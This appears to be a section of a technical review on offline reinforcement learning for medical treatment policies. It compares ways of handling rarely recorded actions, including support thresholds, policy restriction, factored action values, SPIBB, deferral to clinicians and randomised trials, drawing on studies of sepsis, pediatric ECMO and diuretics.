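| A | 60% | 6% | permitted |
| B | 25% | 2.5% | forbidden |
| C | 10% | 91% | permitted |
| D | 3% | 0.3% | forbidden |
| E | 2% | 0.2% | forbidden |

E was forbidden from the start and is now ten times rarer. B was a standard treatment but is now forbidden, without any new evidence against it. If C only looked best by chance and B was better, the next policy can't go back to B. With full automation, B would disappear from the new data.

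A count threshold is less likely to exclude B, since 10,000 new patients would still include 250 cases of it. Pooling equal numbers of old and new records would also raise B's share to about 14%. But older records reflect older care, and the behaviour policy is now a mixture of the doctors' habits and the first policy's recommendations. Sachdeva and colleagues point out that after several rounds of learning, a system that restricts actions may have to evaluate the whole sequence of earlier policies for each decision.

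### When restricting actions did worse than the alternatives

Sachdeva and colleagues compared the support restriction with two other ways of handling actions that have no support. Doing nothing about these actions is a poor choice because it can make a bad policy look as good as a good one. Suppose rewards run from −1 to 0, a good policy is worth −0.1 and a bad one is worth −0.7. If 60% of the bad policy's decisions are actions with no data, and all of these earn −1, the weighted estimate counts them as 0 and values the bad policy at −0.1 too.

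The first alternative is *reward extrapolation*, which fills in a reward for each unsupported action. A designer can assume this reward is the lowest possible or predict it with a regression model fitted to the recorded actions. A *doubly robust* estimator uses such a model and corrects its errors on recorded actions with importance weights.

The second is *policy restriction*. The policy may choose unsupported actions, but only for a limited share $\kappa$ of its decisions overall. Importance weights make this share easy to estimate, because on average

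$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{\pi(a_i \mid s_i)}{\pi_b(a_i \mid s_i)} = 1 - D(\pi \mid \pi_b).$$

If the weights average 0.93, about 7% of the policy's decisions go to unsupported actions.

One test used CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. The action was to name a photograph's class, and the reward was 1 for the right answer. The logged data came from a deliberately undertrained network with 57% accuracy. The other test recast credit-card transaction data as a choice among eight actions. In both tests, any logging probability below 1% was set to zero, and the logging policy was made increasingly decisive so that it dropped more actions.

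Action restriction performed poorly on both datasets and benefited least from additional data. Sachdeva and colleagues suspect that it often removed the best action. Policy restriction and the doubly robust method did well on both. On the photographs, policy restriction reached 88.4% accuracy when 43% of the actions had no support and 84.7% when 81% had none. (The caption labels these figures as error rates, but they can only be accuracies.) The methods that relied on a regression model did much worse when that model had fewer input features, while policy restriction was unaffected.

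This is good evidence that the rule can greatly reduce performance, but the tests favor its rivals. With 81% of the actions removed, only about two of the ten classes remain for each photograph, and the logging network was often wrong. Extrapolation is also easier with photographs, because a picture of a truck resembles other trucks that the network labelled correctly. It may be less reliable in medicine, where two patients with similar charts may need different treatments. And a wrong label harms no one, whereas a hospital that set $\kappa$ to 5% would allow one decision in 20 to be a treatment that no similar patient had received.

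### Borrowing evidence from component treatments

Some rare actions, like the earlier combination of a fluid bolus and a high vasopressor dose, are made up of common ones, so doctors have plenty of experience with each part. Tang and colleagues use this by writing the action value as a sum:

$$Q(s, \mathbf{a}) = \sum_{d=1}^{D} q_d(s, a_d),$$

where $a_d$ is the choice for treatment $d$, such as a fluid dose. With five fluid levels and five vasopressor levels, an ordinary table has 25 separate values in each state. The sum has only nine free values, so each rests on more data.

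Suppose survival is 50% with neither treatment, 60% with fluids alone and 65% with a vasopressor alone. Adding the effects of 10 and 15 points gives a predicted survival of 75% for the combination, even if nobody ever received it. An error in this prediction may not change which option is best. If the true figure is 85% because the treatments reinforce each other, the combination is still the best choice. It is the wrong choice only if the true figure is below 65%, which would mean that interference between the treatments lowers survival by more than 10 points from the prediction.

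Tang and colleagues think the assumption is reasonable for sepsis, since fluids and vasopressors raise blood pressure by different mechanisms. They advise against the method for drugs that counteract each other. Many such interactions are known, and a designer can add a separate term for them.

Tang and colleagues first tested the method in a sepsis simulator with eight possible combinations of three treatments. The method's assumption held only partly, because two of the treatments both affect blood pressure. When the recorded actions were random, the sum did better with fewer than about 5,000 simulated patients, but the ordinary method overtook it as data increased. In the most relevant test, they removed the best action from the record. The ordinary method then did relatively poorly even with large samples, while the sum could still estimate the missing combination's value from its parts.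 They decided when to stop training by using the simulator's true values, which a hospital wouldn't have.

On the hospital records, the factored version of BCQ recommended large fluid doses more often than the ordinary version did, which was closer to clinicians' practice. Estimated 48-hour survival was 91.6% under the factored version and 90.3% under clinicians. The standard error was 2.1 points and the effective sample size was only 178 out of 2,894, so the closer match with clinical practice is more persuasive than the estimated gain in survival.

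Factoring improves the estimate but doesn't change which actions the rule permits, so a threshold on combinations would still forbid the rare ones. To permit them, the designer would have to apply the threshold to each part separately, which would also permit combinations that doctors avoid because the parts interact.

### Keeping rare actions at the clinicians' rate

SPIBB, described in the previous section, chooses actions with little recorded data as often as clinicians did. Golivand Darvishvand and colleagues applied this idea to 78 children on ECMO, with an average of 80 hours of data each. They trained a separate policy for each of four controls: the ECMO machine's blood flow, its oxygen flow, its oxygen concentration and the ventilator's oxygen concentration. Every hour, each policy decided whether to raise, lower or leave unchanged its control.

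The reward had two parts. The first measured whether blood pressure, oxygen levels and other readings moved towards ranges set by doctors. The second was based on a neurological injury score, with 5 points for recovery and penalties of 5 to 10 points for new or continuing injury.

The researchers measured support by grouping the hourly states into 100 clusters and counting the actions in each. An action needed at least $N_\wedge$ cases in its cluster to count as supported, and they tried thresholds of 5, 10 and 15.

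These thresholds are high relative to the size of the clusters. Each training set contained two thirds of the children and about 4,200 hours, an average of 42 hours per cluster. Five cases are about 12% of an average cluster, and 15 are about 36%. Clinicians left the controls unchanged in most hours, so many increases and decreases must have fallen below the thresholds.

In the table, "disagreement" is the share of held-out hours in which the policy's most likely action differed from the clinician's. The balance score combines value and agreement on a scale from 0 to 1.

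| Policy | Estimated value | Disagreement | Balance score |
|---|---|---|---|
| No support rule | −0.18 | 68% | 0.47 |
| N∧ = 5 | −3.04 | 20% | 0.65 |
| N∧ = 10 | −3.56 | 11% | 0.63 |
| N∧ = 15 | −3.56 | 9% | 0.63 |
| Imitation of clinicians | −4.32 | 6% | 0.50 |

In the first column, the estimated value is about 2.9 points lower at $N_\wedge = 5$ than with no support rule, but this difference may not be a real loss. The estimates come from *fitted Q-evaluation*, which fits action values for the finished policy by repeated Bellman updates. For the policy with no support rule, the method has to estimate values for many actions that clinicians rarely took, where it is least reliable. That policy's high value of −0.18 could reflect a real benefit that the rule gives up or an error that it prevents. The points also don't translate into a number of injuries or deaths, and there is no estimate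 for the clinicians themselves, only for a model that imitates them.

A policy that never adjusted the controls would have a high agreement score because it would match clinicians most of the time, including in hours when a child urgently needed a change. The score also penalises all departures from clinicians' actions equally, even those that correct a mistake. It is based only on the policy's most likely action, so it leaves out rare actions that the policy keeps at a low probability.

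The balance score inherits both problems. Its scale depends on the best and worst results among the policies tested, and the difference between 0.65 and 0.63 is too small to justify choosing one threshold over another.

Another weakness of the data is that later hours come mostly from injured children. The researchers kept only the first 48 hours for children whose injury scores stayed normal, but followed children with persistent or worsening injury until their last assessment. Golivand Darvishvand and colleagues warn of unmeasured confounding and write that neither measure establishes clinical safety or a causal benefit.

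Keeping the clinicians' rate also works only if the recorded state shows which patients should get the treatment. In the rescue example, giving it to a random 1.9% of the 10,000 patients would reach about four of the 200 who need it and save one or two of the 76 lives. About 186 others would receive a treatment they don't need. SPIBB with $N_\wedge = 20$ wouldn't keep this rate, because 190 cases are enough to count as well recorded and the treatment looks worse than usual care.

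### Deferring to the clinician

The loop-diuretic policy of Lee and colleagues deferred to doctors in 36 of its 60 patient states, recommended the majority's choice in 22 and recommended a different one in two. Even those two recommendations were common in the record.

The estimated death rate in the test year fell from 6.2% to 5.7%, though the interval for the reduction just included zero. Among patients who passed through either of the two disputed states, it fell from 3.8% to 2.2%. These patients were slightly older and had mildly impaired kidneys, which could explain why doctors hesitated. They also had high levels of a hormone that is a sign of excess fluid, so Lee and colleagues think some would have benefited from treatment. The study suggests that a policy can offer possible improvements while avoiding rare actions, although all its figures come from past records.

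The policy defers only where treatment seems to matter little, so it protects patients only if the estimated effect is right. In the rescue example, the treatment appears to lower survival by 10 percentage points, so the system would probably advise against it with some confidence.

What would save these patients is a doctor who sees the need and overrules the system. The outcome for the 200 then depends on how often this happens:

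| What the hospital does | Survivors among the 200 |
|---|---|
| Current practice | 156 |
| Rule forbids the rescue treatment, nobody overrules it | 80 |
| Doctors overrule it for half of the 190 | 118 |
| Doctors overrule it for all 190 | 156 |
| Chart includes the sign, and everyone who has it is treated | 160 |

Deferral therefore assumes that doctors stay willing to overrule a system that is usually right about the other 9,800 patients.

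### Exceptions and trials

Experts could write a list of treatments that the threshold must not remove, each with its indication. This takes little effort and suits well-understood emergencies, but it only works if the experts think of the indication in advance and it is either in the data or can be entered by someone at the bedside. The list must also recommend the treatment or hand the decision to a doctor, because in the rescue example a learner that was free to choose the treatment would still reject it.

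Simple rules for starting a drug can also be unreliable. Kalimouttou and colleagues tested three rules for starting vasopressin, based on high lactate, a high norepinephrine dose, or blood pressure still low after 12 hours. All three were associated with higher odds of death than the clinicians' decisions. Patients who meet such criteria are already very sick, so confounding may explain part of the association.

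A trial is the only remedy here that can measure the effect of an untried treatment without assuming that it resembles a recorded one. Futoma and colleagues suggest that experts first review patient charts for the options their algorithm finds, and that this review might lead to a trial. Randomisation also gives each treatment a known probability, so the trial's data have good overlap and no hidden confounding of the treatment choice.

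A trial needs more patients when the effect it is meant to detect is smaller. With 80% power, it needs about 40 to 50 patients to detect a rise in survival from 40% to 80%, provided that it enrols patients who have the indication, and about 3,000 to detect a fall in mortality from 41% to 36%. If the indication is rare, recruiting even 40 to 50 patients may require several hospitals.

Some trials would be unethical, and Golivand Darvishvand and colleagues rule out testing new strategies on children whose lives depend on the current standard of care. But where doctors consider two treatments equally good, a hospital could keep assigning a small share of patients at random after it adopts a policy. Randomly assigning 5% of similar patients to treatment B would keep B above a 3% threshold and produce 500 unconfounded outcomes per 10,000 patients.
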